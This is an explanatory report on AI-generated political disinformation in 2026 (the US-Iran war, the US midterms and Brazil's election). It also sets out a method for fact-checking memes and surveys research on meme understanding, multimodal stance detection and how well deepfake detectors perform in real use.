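The war began on 28 February 2026 with US and Israeli attacks. Early on, *Tehran Times*, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X and said they showed US radar equipment in Qatar, now "completely destroyed". Researchers found that somebody had used AI to alter a Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain from the previous year, according to an AFP report in the Taipei Times (2026).

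In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, the Australian news agency AAP also points out that the "after" picture contains buildings missing from the "before" picture. It adds that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark that the company's AI products leave in their output. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, and the Arab fact-checking site Misbar rejected the picture as well. According to the Reuters Institute, the newspaper's post had almost a million views, a figure that presumably comes from X's counter.

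The picture resembled real events closely enough that a reader who half-remembered the news had some reason to accept it. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid, the US air base in Qatar, and genuine satellite images show damage to the base in Bahrain, including to a white dome that appears in the faked pair. But the picture was not evidence of damage at either base. Another fake of a wrecked radar in Qatar was on X by 3 March, and Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that it looked nothing like the real installation.

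Whoever altered the *Tehran Times* image must have known that no satellite had photographed the damage it shows. Nobody has shown that the newspaper knew, so calling its post disinformation would go beyond the evidence.

Iran's embassies mostly made jokes. In *Iran's diplomats launch a meme war*, Sikora and Bodnar (2026) compared about 150 X accounts of Iranian diplomats and officials over the 50 days before and after the war began.

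| | 9 January to 27 February | 28 February to 18 April | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 10,500 | 40,000 | 3.8 times |
| Views | 55 million | 896 million | 16 times |
| Views per post | 5,200 | 22,400 | 4.3 times |
| Likes | 660,000 | 22 million | 33 times |
| Comments | 191,000 | 870,000 | 4.6 times |

The sixteenfold rise in views came about equally from more posts and from more views per post. Some of the increase in views per post must be due to the war itself, which made people curious about what Iranian officials had to say. Sikora and Bodnar argue that the war alone cannot explain the growth. That seems likely, but a comparison of before and after cannot separate the war's effect from other causes. They also report 76 million shares, more than three times the number of likes. This is strange because the most-liked post had 216,000 likes and the most-shared only 46,000 shares,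 so the share count is probably the least reliable of their totals.

ASL19's *Inside the Influence Network of Iran's Diplomatic Missions on X* (2026) reports nearly 600 million views for 98 embassy and consulate accounts up to 10 May. It makes sense that this is lower than ISD's count, despite the longer period, because ISD also included the accounts of the foreign minister and the speaker of parliament, which were among the most popular.

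The most-viewed post, with 24.1 million views, came from the embassy in Tajikistan. Trump had posted an image that appeared to show him as Jesus, and the embassy responded with an AI video in which Jesus slaps him into a pit of fire. A German creator made another video, in which Trump sings a parody of a 1980s pop song, and the embassy in South Africa reposted it. An embassy that reposts foreigners' jokes doesn't need a studio or much knowledge of the audience.

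The White House also posted memes on its official accounts, combining footage of real bombings with clips from *Top Gun* and *Braveheart* and references to the video game *Wii Sports*. Brooking sees no story in them, only a threat of more destruction if the other side does not comply, whereas the Lego-style videos tell a story over several minutes. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch worries that both kinds of video make war look like a game and so make harm to civilians easier to accept. ISD and RRM Canada counted only views of Iranian and pro-Iranian material, so their figures cannot be used to compare how many people each government reached.

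Much of the plainly false material has not been shown to come from either government. Posts by the two networks that ISD studied received more than a billion views in the first month. Verified4War's false claims that Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, was dead drew 43 million views, and the most popular came from an account called "USA ARMY NEWS". BRICS4CLICKS got 11 million views for an AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv, which was labelled as AI-generated. Iranian embassies and a Russian diplomat shared some of its posts, but ISD found no other sign of state involvement and could not tell whether the motive was money or conviction. PolitiFact also notes that many accounts spreading false stories about the war have no known link to the Iranian government.

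RRM Canada cites ISD experts for the estimate that "Iran's broader AI-driven operations" had over a billion views in the first month. If these are the same billion views counted for the two networks, whose ownership is unknown, then they have been attributed to a state campaign.

The fakes also gave people an excuse to reject real pictures. After a US strike killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, opposition media and accounts in the Iranian diaspora dismissed real images of the casualties as AI-generated. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation WITNESS says they relied on impressions, such as the lighting being too good. The false claim spread widely before investigators confirmed the images.

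### The US midterms

In early September 2026 Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned of AI videos on X in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and other celebrities appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats in the 3 November congressional elections. The clips carried the logos of real news outlets and made false accusations against politicians. Bot Blocker attributed them to a Russian bot network known as Matryoshka. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, collects this and several other investigations.

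The audience was probably much smaller than the view counts. Bloomberg found that posts by these bots gained up to 200,000 views in the first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. The Iranian embassy's joke about the keys had 6.9 million views and over 93,000 likes, about 13 likes per thousand views. At that rate, a clip with 200,000 real views would get about 2,700 likes. The comparison is rough because jokes and attack videos attract different reactions, but that difference seems unlikely to explain why the bots' posts got almost no likes.

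It is less clear why anyone would pay for views that don't come from people. A high view count may persuade real users or journalists that a clip matters, and may impress whoever is funding the operation.

A separate network appeared to do better. On 20 October, videos on X baselessly accused James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, of sexual assault, and one post passed 1.3 million views. Researchers at Clemson University and the companies Graphika and Alethea told NBC News that the source was Storm-1516, a Russian operation linked to military intelligence. Accounts associated with Storm-1516 had also reposted BRICS4CLICKS material about Iran that spring, according to ISD.

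The public learned of the US government's assessment only through Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who told Politico they had received a classified intelligence report describing Moscow's use of AI to spread disinformation about candidates and undermine trust in the elections. Both are Democrats, the party the celebrity clips attacked, though they added that Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine. The agencies had found no proven attempt to break into voting systems. The lawmakers' account does not mention the celebrity clips, so the attribution of those clips to Russia still depends on Bot Blocker. That attribution is plausible, given the other evidence of Russian activity, but weaker than a public statement by the intelligence agencies would be.

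### Brazil's openly artificial campaigners

Brazil's presidential election went to a runoff on 25 October 2026 between President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. One of the best-known voices on Bolsonaro's side was Dona Maria, an AI-generated elderly Black woman who complained on TikTok and Instagram about Lula's Workers' Party and corruption. Her creator, Daniel Cristiano, supports Bolsonaro. Her TikTok profile described her as both "AI-generated" and "the voice of the Brazilian people".

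*How Pro-Bolsonaro Deep Fakes Have Fueled Disinformation Amid Brazil's Elections* (Panamerican Dispatch, 2026) reports that by April she had 730,000 followers on Instagram and 261,100 on TikTok. These are the platforms' counts of accounts, and some followers may be amused by her or hostile to her. The article covers only pro-Bolsonaro fakes, so it cannot show how much Lula's supporters did the same.

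Dona Maria borrows the credibility of a type of person rather than of a known individual. Rafaela Ferreira, a researcher at Brazil's Institute for Research on Internet and Society, says the makers chose the character so that working-class viewers would identify with her, and that her age adds authority. A viewer can know that she is artificial and still feel that she speaks for real people. Under the scoring rule that Rothermel and colleagues use, being synthetic would not count against her because her profile openly labels her as such, so a checker would have to test what she said about the Workers' Party.

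The party and its allies took that approach only in part. They asked the Superior Electoral Court, which oversees elections, to suspend the account, arguing that it spread false information and facts taken out of context. The court did not order a removal, but TikTok and Instagram deleted the accounts anyway, and Cristiano immediately opened new ones. In the same month, the court published rules requiring explicit labels on AI-generated campaign material. By the last days before the runoff, most of Dona Maria's videos were gone, apart from reposts on small accounts. Videos of another artificial woman dancing beside Bolsonaro at a rally were still circulating, with millions of views.

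On 13 October, Eduarda Campopiano, who had just won a seat in a state assembly, posted an unlabeled picture on X of a Black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo after a Workers' Party protest. "They say they defend the workers, but who cleans the dirt?" she wrote. The post had 2 million views. The court's rules allow fines of roughly $1,000 to $6,000 for omitting the AI label. Ferreira explains that party supporters really had left graffiti, but AI had added the cleaner. Pointing out only that the woman is not real would be accurate, but it would not answer the accusation that the party leaves its mess for workers to clean up, since some real person presumably had to clean the street.

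## Working out what a meme claims and which side it takes

To answer the accusation behind the São Paulo picture, someone first has to work out exactly what it is. The same is true of most memes, because their makers leave the main point unsaid.

### A meme that changes sides

In an invented example, a photograph shows a car buried in snow up to its roof, with the text "Global warming strikes again". The reader has to work out whether the post supports or opposes the view that climate change is a serious problem.

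| What the judge considers | Implied claim | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| The words alone | Warming has caused another disaster | Supports |
| The picture alone | None, beyond the fact that it snowed heavily | None |
| Words and picture | Heavy snow shows that the planet is not warming | Opposes |
| Words, picture and context: the post is in a forum that collects bad memes, under the title "Dad has disproved physics" | The same claim, held up for ridicule | The maker opposes, the poster supports |

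On their own, the words read like a complaint about the climate. The snow makes them sarcastic, which reverses the stance. The forum reverses it again, because the person who posted the meme is mocking it. The claim is the same in the last two rows, and it is false, since one snowfall is very weak evidence about the planet's average temperature over decades. A program that read only the words would identify this post's stance correctly by accident, and most tests would count its answer as correct.

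### Seven steps

Each step uses the results of the earlier ones, so an early mistake usually carries through to the end.

1. Transcribe the text. This includes the title of the post, the account name, logos and small print, and a note of which part of the picture each phrase sits on. Software often does this badly. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *What Media Frames Reveal About Stance*, found that the output of one text-reading program needed about 61 single-character corrections per meme. If some words play no part in the final claim, the judge has probably misread something.
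2. Describe the picture without interpreting it. "A car under deep snow" is a description, and "proof against warming" is not. The judge has to choose which details matter, and a good rule is to keep whatever the text refers to and anything that looks out of place. One model that Zhou and colleagues tested tended to take flames as a statement that warming is real, although flames can be a metaphor or just part of the background.
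3. Identify the template and the people. A familiar template comes with a rule for reading its captions, as "Success Kid" does. A reading that ignores the role the template gives a character is suspect, and so is a name that rests only on a resemblance.
4. Recover the event and the thread. The judge needs the date, the forum and the post that the meme answers, and can stop searching when new context no longer changes the claim. If the reading of a topical meme would suit any forum in any year, the event is probably still missing.
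5. Write the implied claim as one sentence that evidence could contradict. It should say what the audience would take from the post and nothing more extreme. For the snow meme, "heavy snow shows that the planet is not warming" is fair, and "climate scientists are liars" goes too far. If two audiences would draw different claims, write both. If no evidence could contradict the sentence, it is an opinion and there is nothing to fact-check.
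6. Name the target, which may be a person, a policy, an idea or somebody else's post. When two judges agree on what a meme means but disagree about its stance, they often have different targets in mind.
7. Assign the stance and say whose it is. The maker, the poster and a person who uses the meme in a reply can all take different sides. "Neutral" and "cannot tell" have to be available as answers. A label that rests only on the tone of the words is likely to be wrong for sarcastic posts.

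### Knowing what a meme refers to

Current AI models do the second step much better than the third and fourth. *MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 vision-language models (large AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text) to explain 1,253 Chinese and English memes, about half of them from anime, comics and games. The researchers marked each explanation against a checklist of about 12 items, covering what the picture shows, who or what appears in it, the background a reader needs, and how these produce the joke. An explanation succeeded only if it passed every item. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 60.3%, and only two other models scored above 40%.

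All 26 models covered a meme's visible content more reliably than the background knowledge needed to understand it, and for the best model the gap was 22.6 percentage points. One meme shows Zhuge Liang, a strategist in ancient China, mourning his rival Zhou Yu while holding an Oscar statuette. The joke is that his grief is a performance. A model correctly described an ancient official with an Oscar, but did not recognise him and thought the scene was about political scheming.

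Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-ranked model, also turned the human explanations into checklists and was one of the two judges, which could have biased the results in its favor. But an item passed only if the other judge, GPT-5.1, agreed, and the two judges ranked the models almost identically, so the order is probably about right. The team picked memes that depend on specialist knowledge, so many political memes are presumably easier.

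Wang and colleagues built a system that first looks up a meme's characters in a database and then searches the web for their background. It raised the success rates of four models by between 3.6 and 7.4 points, but all four models' explanations then covered less of what was visible in the picture. A human checker who has spent an hour reading about a meme's history can also overlook visible details, so it is worth looking at the image again before writing the claim.

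*MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent, a program in which a language model chooses each next step, to search for information about a meme. The agent reads the text in the image and looks up the three most similar entries in a database of more than 21,000 known memes. If the model rates the evidence as insufficient or contradictory, the agent runs a reverse image search and then searches the web, refining its queries as it goes. Finally, it writes an 11-part report, including the meme's meaning, origin, spread, audience and possible dangers.

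On 100 real memes, three raters gave these reports an average of 4.84 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for GPT-4o working from the image alone. The gains were especially clear for meaning, origin and spread, which require outside facts. In a smaller test on 20 memes, the two kinds of online search contributed most. The raters belonged to the research team, although they did not know which system had written which report, and their agreement was only moderate. They also seem to have marked generously, since GPT-4o averaged 4.13 even though a model with no access to recent news should struggle with recent memes.

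A meme's meaning depends on where somebody posted it as well as on what it shows. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MemeReaCon*, give the example of a meme about the difference between a "stack" and a "heap", which programmers would read as two kinds of computer memory and other people as ways of piling things up. The team collected 1,565 posts from five Reddit forums, keeping the title and the most popular comment with each meme. They asked models whether the post's text explained the meme or the meme illustrated the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 83.2% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. It scored 85.7% in a general meme forum and 72.3% in the programmers' forum.

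The models did worse when they had to state the poster's intention in their own words. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9% on a measure of word overlap with a human answer, but this measure is crude because it penalizes correct answers that use different words. The kinds of error are more informative. Ordinary vision-language models most often ignored the title or comments, which caused 41.7% of their errors. For models that reason at length before answering, that share was 22.5%, but in 32.9% of their errors the model began with a correct reading and went wrong as the answer grew longer. This is a reason to limit the claim to one sentence.

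### What a good sentence is worth

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment shows how much that sentence matters. They collected 1,184 climate memes from 47 Reddit forums and labelled each maker as convinced that climate change is real, sceptical, or neither. A second person labelled 200 of the memes, and the two sets of labels agreed closely (0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also labelled each meme's framing (the aspects of the issue it emphasises), such as the damage from warming or the idea that the public is being misled.

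About 78% of the makers were convinced, so plain accuracy is a poor guide. In the 235 memes used for testing, a program that always answered "convinced" would be right 81% of the time. Researchers therefore use macro-F1. For each label, precision (p) is the share of the program's uses of that label that are correct, and recall (r) is the share of the memes deserving that label that the program finds. The two combine as

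F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

Macro-F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores. The program that always answers "convinced" has a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 there is 0.89. Its F1 is 0 on the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.89 / 3, or about 30%.

The team tested two small vision-language models, LLaVA and Molmo, and gave them four similar labelled memes as examples. The table shows their macro-F1 scores for stance with different kinds of help.

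| Input | LLaVA | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| The meme alone | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| With a corrected transcript | 44.1% | 34.7% |
| With a caption written by an AI model | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| With a caption written by a person | 56.7% | 49.5% |

Mistral, a text-only model, scored 60.5% when given the human caption instead of the meme, better than either model that was given the picture. The caption writers had been told to describe the message the meme conveys, so they had already done most of the interpreting, and Mistral only had to classify a sentence. Interpreting the meme was evidently harder than classifying the caption.

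The exact numbers deserve some caution because only 32 of the test memes were sceptical and 13 were neither, and larger models probably write better captions for themselves. The captions also did not help LLaVA identify a meme's framing. It scored 45.6% on that task from the meme alone, while a program that found no theme in any meme would have scored 44.0%.

### When the picture helps with stance

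Many misleading posts are a few lines of text with a picture attached, rather than memes. *Multi-modal Stance Detection* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) supplied the standard test material for such posts, five datasets with 17,544 examples from Twitter. They cover 12 targets, including Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the 2020 election, the drug chloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19, several company mergers, and Russia and Ukraine. Three people labelled each example. The text of one post, "It is exactly what I want to say!!!", names nobody, but with its image the post is against Trump and in favour of Biden, so it gets a different label for each target.

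The image conveyed a stance in nearly half of the examples, but models given only the image did badly, while models given only the text did fairly well. Adding the image to a strong text model had mixed results. On posts about Biden, GPT-4 scored 66.4% from the text alone, and its version with vision scored 72.8%. On posts about the merger of the health companies CVS and Aetna, the score fell from 63.1% to 44.6% when the images were added. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to the complexity of many of the images in the posts about the merger and chloroquine. These are 2023 models, so the drop would probably be smaller now.

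The researchers also built their own system, which analyzes the text and image in relation to the target. About 70% of the 300 errors they examined involved an image with content relevant to the stance. Memes were about twice as common among these images as in the data as a whole.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the image from their Reddit posts, one model's score for explaining how the parts of a post fit together fell by 34 points, compared with only 12 when they removed the post's text. The likely explanation is that more than half of those memes have essential words inside the picture, so removing the image also removed much of the text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the visual content mattered more than the language.

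Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MM-StanceDet*, tried to handle text and image more carefully. Their system first retrieves the three most similar labelled posts, each with an explanation of its label. One agent then analyses the text, another the image, and a third looks for conflicts between them. Three more agents each argue for a different position: that the post supports the target, opposes it or is neutral. A judge weighs their arguments and decides.

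Lu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that the system consistently beats all its rivals on Liang and colleagues' datasets. It has the highest score on 6 of the 12 targets when examples about the same target are available, and on 4 of 10 when they are not. The comparison also leaves out the stronger version of Liang and colleagues' system. With that version's published scores included, the new system would lead on only 4 of 12 and 3 of 10. On posts about the merger of Disney and Fox, it scored 67.8%, while BERT, a much older text-only model trained on similar posts, scored 81.5%. The debating agents look most useful for the war in Ukraine. On posts about Ukraine itself, they scored 64.0%, about 4 points above the best rival in the comparison.

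Here too, how much the picture adds depends on the subject. For Trump, the text agent alone scored 67.5%, the image agent 42.3% and the whole system 70.1%. For the merger of Anthem and Cigna, the text agent scored 63.3% and the whole system 71.9%. When Lu and colleagues replaced half of the retrieved examples with random ones, the score for Trump fell only to 68.9%. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it may also mean that the examples matter less than the design suggests. Removing them altogether, however, lowered the average score.

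### Reading the thread

A meme is often a reply to someone. The snow meme would mock the marchers if it appeared under a post announcing a climate march, but it could be a friendly contribution under a post that makes fun of people who deny climate change. *MMDS-Bench* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) labels how replies relate to posts in 3,482 pairs from X, where both the post and the reply contain an image. It sorts the replies into seven types: agreement, disagreement, elaboration, a sincere question, neutral, unrelated and unclassifiable.

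Of the 12 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79.9% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 42.2%. The macro-F1 understates how well the model did on most pairs. Agreement and disagreement make up 87% of the pairs, and the model's F1 on those was above 85%. Sincere questions determine a seventh of the macro-F1, although the whole collection contains only five of them.

More worryingly, the models too often label replies as disagreements. Across all 12 models, this happened with 39.6% of the real agreements and 58.7% of the replies that human annotators considered unclassifiable. One plausible reason is that a mocking image looks hostile even when the poster and the person they are answering are laughing at somebody else. A judge can catch this by asking whom the reply mocks before deciding which side it takes.

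Ding and colleagues also had models explain their answers for 800 of the pairs, and three other models marked the explanations out of 5. Where the final label was wrong, the average marks were 4.5 for understanding the post and 4.2 for understanding the reply, but 2.2 for explaining the relation between them. The marking models could see the correct label, so a low mark for the relation was almost certain. The high marks for the separate messages are more informative because they show that the models often understood both messages but still chose the wrong label.

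The team marked each pair for five kinds of difficulty, including sarcasm, an unclear original post and a complicated link between text and image. Average accuracy was 76% on pairs with none of these and 26% on the 58 pairs with all five. People also found the task hard. Two annotators' agreement was 0.74, where 1 is perfect, and they often disagreed about whether a reply expressed agreement or only elaborated.

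Replies can also mislead a checker who uses them to work out what a meme meant. Zhao and colleagues found that 23.7% of the top comments on their memes were not meant literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the poster's intention in 76.1% of cases when a comment disagreed with the post plainly, but in 52.0% when the disagreement was sarcastic. So a checker should not count a comment such as "wow, great science" as support before looking at who wrote it and how others answered.

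### Stance and truth

People repeat false claims to mock or correct them, so a false claim in a post is weak evidence that the poster believes it.

Zhou and colleagues labelled 387 memes "hoax" because they question whether politicians, the media or environmentalists are honest about climate change. Only 159 of these (41%) came from sceptics, so anyone who used the theme to pick out deniers would be wrong more often than right. The paper gives a 76% chance that a meme with this theme is sceptical, but that figure appears to treat the two sides as equally common. In the collection, meme makers who are convinced of climate change far outnumber sceptics, and they too accuse people of lying about the climate.

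The collection also contains about 90 memes from r/TheRightCantMeme, a forum that points its members to left-wing alternatives to Reddit and evidently exists to make fun of right-wing memes. The labels describe the maker's stance, and 83.5% of these memes are labelled sceptical, but the people who posted them there were presumably laughing at them. A program trained on these labels could identify the maker's stance correctly and still be wrong about nearly every poster's. A platform that used it to find people spreading climate denial could end up punishing opponents of the claim.

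The opposite error is also possible, because a post on the wrong side of a scientific question can contain a true statement. Of the sceptical memes, 45.6% question whether current climate policies are appropriate or effective. Some of these criticisms will be accurate, and each needs checking on its own merits. Zhou and colleagues' definition of a sceptic also includes opposing regulation and putting individual freedom and commerce first, which are political values that evidence about temperature cannot refute.

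A record of the judgment should therefore list the claim and the stance separately. For the snow meme in the mocking forum, it would read: "Claim: heavy snow shows that the planet is not warming. Maker: asserts it. Poster: ridicules it." A fact-checker can then rate the claim false without accusing the poster of anything.

### Satire and the frozen politician

Jokes cause the most trouble at the fifth step, because their literal and implied meanings can differ so much. A user on X joked that a politician standing behind a barrier looked frozen "in an ice cube". X-POSE, a dataset of posts from X, labels the post as misinformation, even though 185 of the 192 people who rated its Community Note found the note unhelpful.

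The post's literal meaning is that the politician is inside a block of ice. That is false, but no sensible reader would believe it, so it is not what the post claims. The post implies that the politician looks ridiculous, which is an opinion. The fifth step therefore ends with no checkable claim, and the right result is "nothing to check". The label seems to rest on the assumption that the existence of a note proves the post was misleading, although 96% of the raters had rejected the note. The label also does harm beyond this post, because a program would lose marks for correctly recognising the joke.

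More capable models alone would not solve this problem, because the fault is in the labels. Irony is also difficult in itself. Given a human-written caption, LLaVA got the stance right for 79% of the 33 ironic memes in Zhou and colleagues' test set, compared with 87% across the whole set, though 33 memes is a small sample.

Some jokes make factual claims that need checking. The snow meme is a joke, but it implies something about the planet that many people believe and that evidence can refute. A checker should ask what a reader would believe about the world after getting the joke. If the reader would believe nothing new, as with the ice cube, the checker can move on. When the joke does imply a factual statement, the checker should test that statement and ignore the comic exaggeration around it.

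Some readers will not get the joke, especially if someone has cropped a satirical site's name out of a screenshot. For them the literal statement is the claim, and it needs checking even if the joke was obvious to the first audience. If several people in the replies ask when it happened or who is responsible, they have taken it as news.

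## Checking whether a picture or video is fake

Writing down the claim first shows whether the file is worth testing. The claim in the snow meme is false whether or not the photograph is genuine, so testing the photograph would add little. A clip of a politician admitting to taking a bribe does need testing, because the recording is the evidence for the claim.

Companies and research groups offer tools for detecting fake pictures and videos, and several of the companies advertise accuracy above 98%. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested nine commercial tools on political images from social media, and four were right less than 65% of the time.

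### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each file a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the file more closely resembles the fakes in the detector's training data. Someone sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and the detector flags every file that reaches it. The detection rate is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine files that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

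Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two genuine files score 0.7 and 0.2, the fake has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector with a high AUC can still miss fakes if its threshold is badly set. If every fake scored 0.3 and every genuine file 0.1, the AUC would be 1, but a program with a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing.

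A detector's accuracy, meaning the share of files it labels correctly, depends on the mix of real and fake files in the test. Of the 173 political videos that Lin and colleagues collected, 81.5% were fake, so a program that labeled every video fake would be 81.5% accurate. None of the three commercial video tools they tested reached that accuracy.

### What detectors look for

The simplest kind of detector is a classifier. Its developers label thousands of genuine and fake files, then adjust a neural network until its scores separate the two groups. Because nobody specifies which features to use, the network can pick up faults that no person has noticed, but it can also pick up irrelevant differences. If only the genuine pictures in the collection had been compressed, for example, the network could separate the groups by detecting compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026)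 reports this problem with GenImage, a collection of millions of pictures in which differences in compression and resolution had inflated detectors' scores.

Frequency and noise detectors filter out the visible content and search the remainder for the regular patterns that a generator's decoder leaves, or for a patch whose noise doesn't match the rest. They depend less on the subject of the picture. Lin and colleagues tested 15 academic and government detectors, and SRM, which is of this kind, had the highest AUC on political images, 0.75. F3Net, another of this kind, scored 0.72 on images but only 0.57 on videos. These detectors miss fakes that have lost their fine detail, and they can flag a genuine photograph that somebody has put through an AI enhancement tool.

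Blending-edge detectors look for the seam around a pasted face. Developers can train them on a photograph blended with a slightly altered copy of itself. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reports that this training usually raises a detector's AUC by several percentage points on datasets it wasn't trained on. This makes sense because a seam looks much the same whichever program made the face. But these detectors miss fully generated video and can flag a retouched portrait as fake.

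Some detectors follow a video over time, either by comparing embeddings of the face in each frame to see whether the identity drifts or by checking whether the lips match the sound. These checks work on fakes made frame by frame but are less effective when a generator produces many frames together. On *DF26* (2026), a test built from current video generators and scenes of public speaking, detectors of this type did poorly despite high scores on CelebDF++, a collection of manipulated face videos. Lip checks can also flag a dubbed interview as fake, because the lips don't match the words even though nobody has altered the picture. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) list confusing dubbed videos with lip-synced ones among the common mistakes of their trained staff.

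Another approach starts from a large vision model that has already learned from a huge number of pictures, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The model turns a picture into an embedding, e, and the developers train only a short final step:

score = w · e + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, and b is a constant. With so few numbers to adjust, the detector is less able to memorise the quirks of one generator. Results still depend heavily on training. Chandra and colleagues found that one detector of this design had an AUC of 0.56, and after they retrained it on their own material it classified everything as fake. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) used the same approach with better settings and reached 81% accuracy on the same collection, 18 points more than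 before, so the earlier failure was evidently due to tuning.

A single embedding sums up a whole picture, so a small edit in one corner may hardly change the embedding. Other kinds of detector also struggle with small edits. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes an altered image of a woman arrested in Minneapolis, which the White House posted. Most of the detectors tested rated the image as real, and most also missed the AI edits that the newspaper made to genuine photographs.

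### Laboratory scores and real clips

On FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated videos, the best program Rössler and colleagues trained was right about 99% of the time on uncompressed material and about 81% after heavy compression. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which ended in 2020, the winning program correctly classified about 65% of videos that the entrants had never seen. Later detectors score almost perfectly on the old collections. One listed in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* has an AUC of about 0.99 on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, another standard set, but only about 0.8 on WildDeepfake, whose videos come from the internet.

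Chandra and colleagues collected media that users of the detection site TrueMedia.org and of X had flagged as possibly AI-made during 2024. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The team labelled each item mainly by tracing its source and looking for faults, then ran detectors that anyone can download. They report that AUC was on average 50% lower for video and 45% lower for images than on the tests the developers had used. The scores printed for the three video detectors work out at a fall of about 41%, which is still large.

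The table sets some of these results beside newer ones from Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *CivicBench*.

| Detector | What it analyses | AUC on a standard test | AUC on harder material |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilDIRE | Images | 0.99 | 0.52, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
| GenConViT | Video frames | 0.96 | 0.63, Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
| STREAM | The compressed video stream | 0.99 | 0.71, CivicBench |
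| CLIP probe | Video frames, through a pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.78, CivicBench |
| ReStraV | Change from frame to frame | 0.65 | 0.45, CivicBench |

Paid tools did better on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The best reached 78% accuracy on video and 82% on images. When the image tool flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Castaneda and colleagues' detector came within one percentage point of the image tool's accuracy, so paid products may do better because of their training data and upkeep more than any secret method.

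Lin and colleagues tested detectors on political material, using 232 images and 173 videos that circulated between 2018 and September 2025. No academic or government detector had an AUC above 0.75. The best commercial image tool, Reality Defender, was 93.5% accurate and missed 5.5% of the fake images. These figures imply that it also flagged 4 of the 32 genuine images as fake, though 32 images are too few to estimate a false alarm rate reliably.

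CivicBench measures how well detectors identify clips made by recent video generators. Cakiroglu and colleagues wrote 1,350 prompts for scenes such as speeches, press briefings and protests, all with invented politicians, and ran them through eight generators that anyone can download. They compared the 10,800 clips with 2,632 genuine ones from sources such as the White House, the US Senate and the Kremlin. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine clips, the best published detector caught 39% of the fakes and the worst caught 1%.

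The team's own detector caught 78% under the same conditions. The team also built the test, but did not train the detector on any of the test clips. The detection rate ranged from 59% to nearly 100%, depending on which generator made the clips. On a separate set of 71 real official statements and 213 fakes from *DF26*, the detector's AUC was 0.72. None of the published detectors scored above 0.46 on that set, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

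### Why reposting and new generators lower scores

A file on somebody's phone has usually passed through several rounds of processing. JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern:

stored strength = step × round(strength / step)

Image compression rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a set step, and the steps are larger for fine patterns, which people barely notice. Suppose a generator leaves a fine pattern with a strength of 4. If the step is 3, the file stores a strength of 3 and the trace survives. If the step is 10, then 4/10 rounds to 0 and the trace is lost. Video compression also rounds away fine detail, so every upload can remove some evidence. *Deepfakes in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that traces in small areas, such as the mouth of a lip-synced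 speaker, disappear first.

Resizing a picture can change or erase the patterns that detectors look for. Halving its width and height makes a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels repeat every 4, and largely averages out one that repeats every 2. A detector trained to expect the original spacing may find nothing. Cropping can cut away the genuine surroundings that a program needs for comparison, or leave too little of a face. Incode, a commercial tool designed for identity checks, rejects files in which it finds no face or only a very small one.

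Lin and colleagues applied five further changes to their political files, including compression, blur and rotation, and most detectors' AUC changed by less than a tenth. The researchers suggest that social media had already degraded the files. Some of the academic detectors were also barely better than guessing to begin with, so they couldn't get much worse. The result doesn't show that an original file is safe to upload. The first upload may destroy the evidence, so a checker should always ask the source for the earliest copy.

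Detectors can also mistake fakes from new generators for genuine files, because a classifier learns to separate genuine files from the fakes its developers had. Two of the three video detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested, GenConViT and FTCN, were on average about 21 percentage points less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models. Retraining on some recent clips of that kind reduced the gap to about 5 points. On videos with manipulation outside the face, such as an altered object or location, the gap grew after retraining, from about 17 points to about 35. Retrained image detectors were also about 9 points less accurate on pictures with text over them, which is a problem for checking memes.

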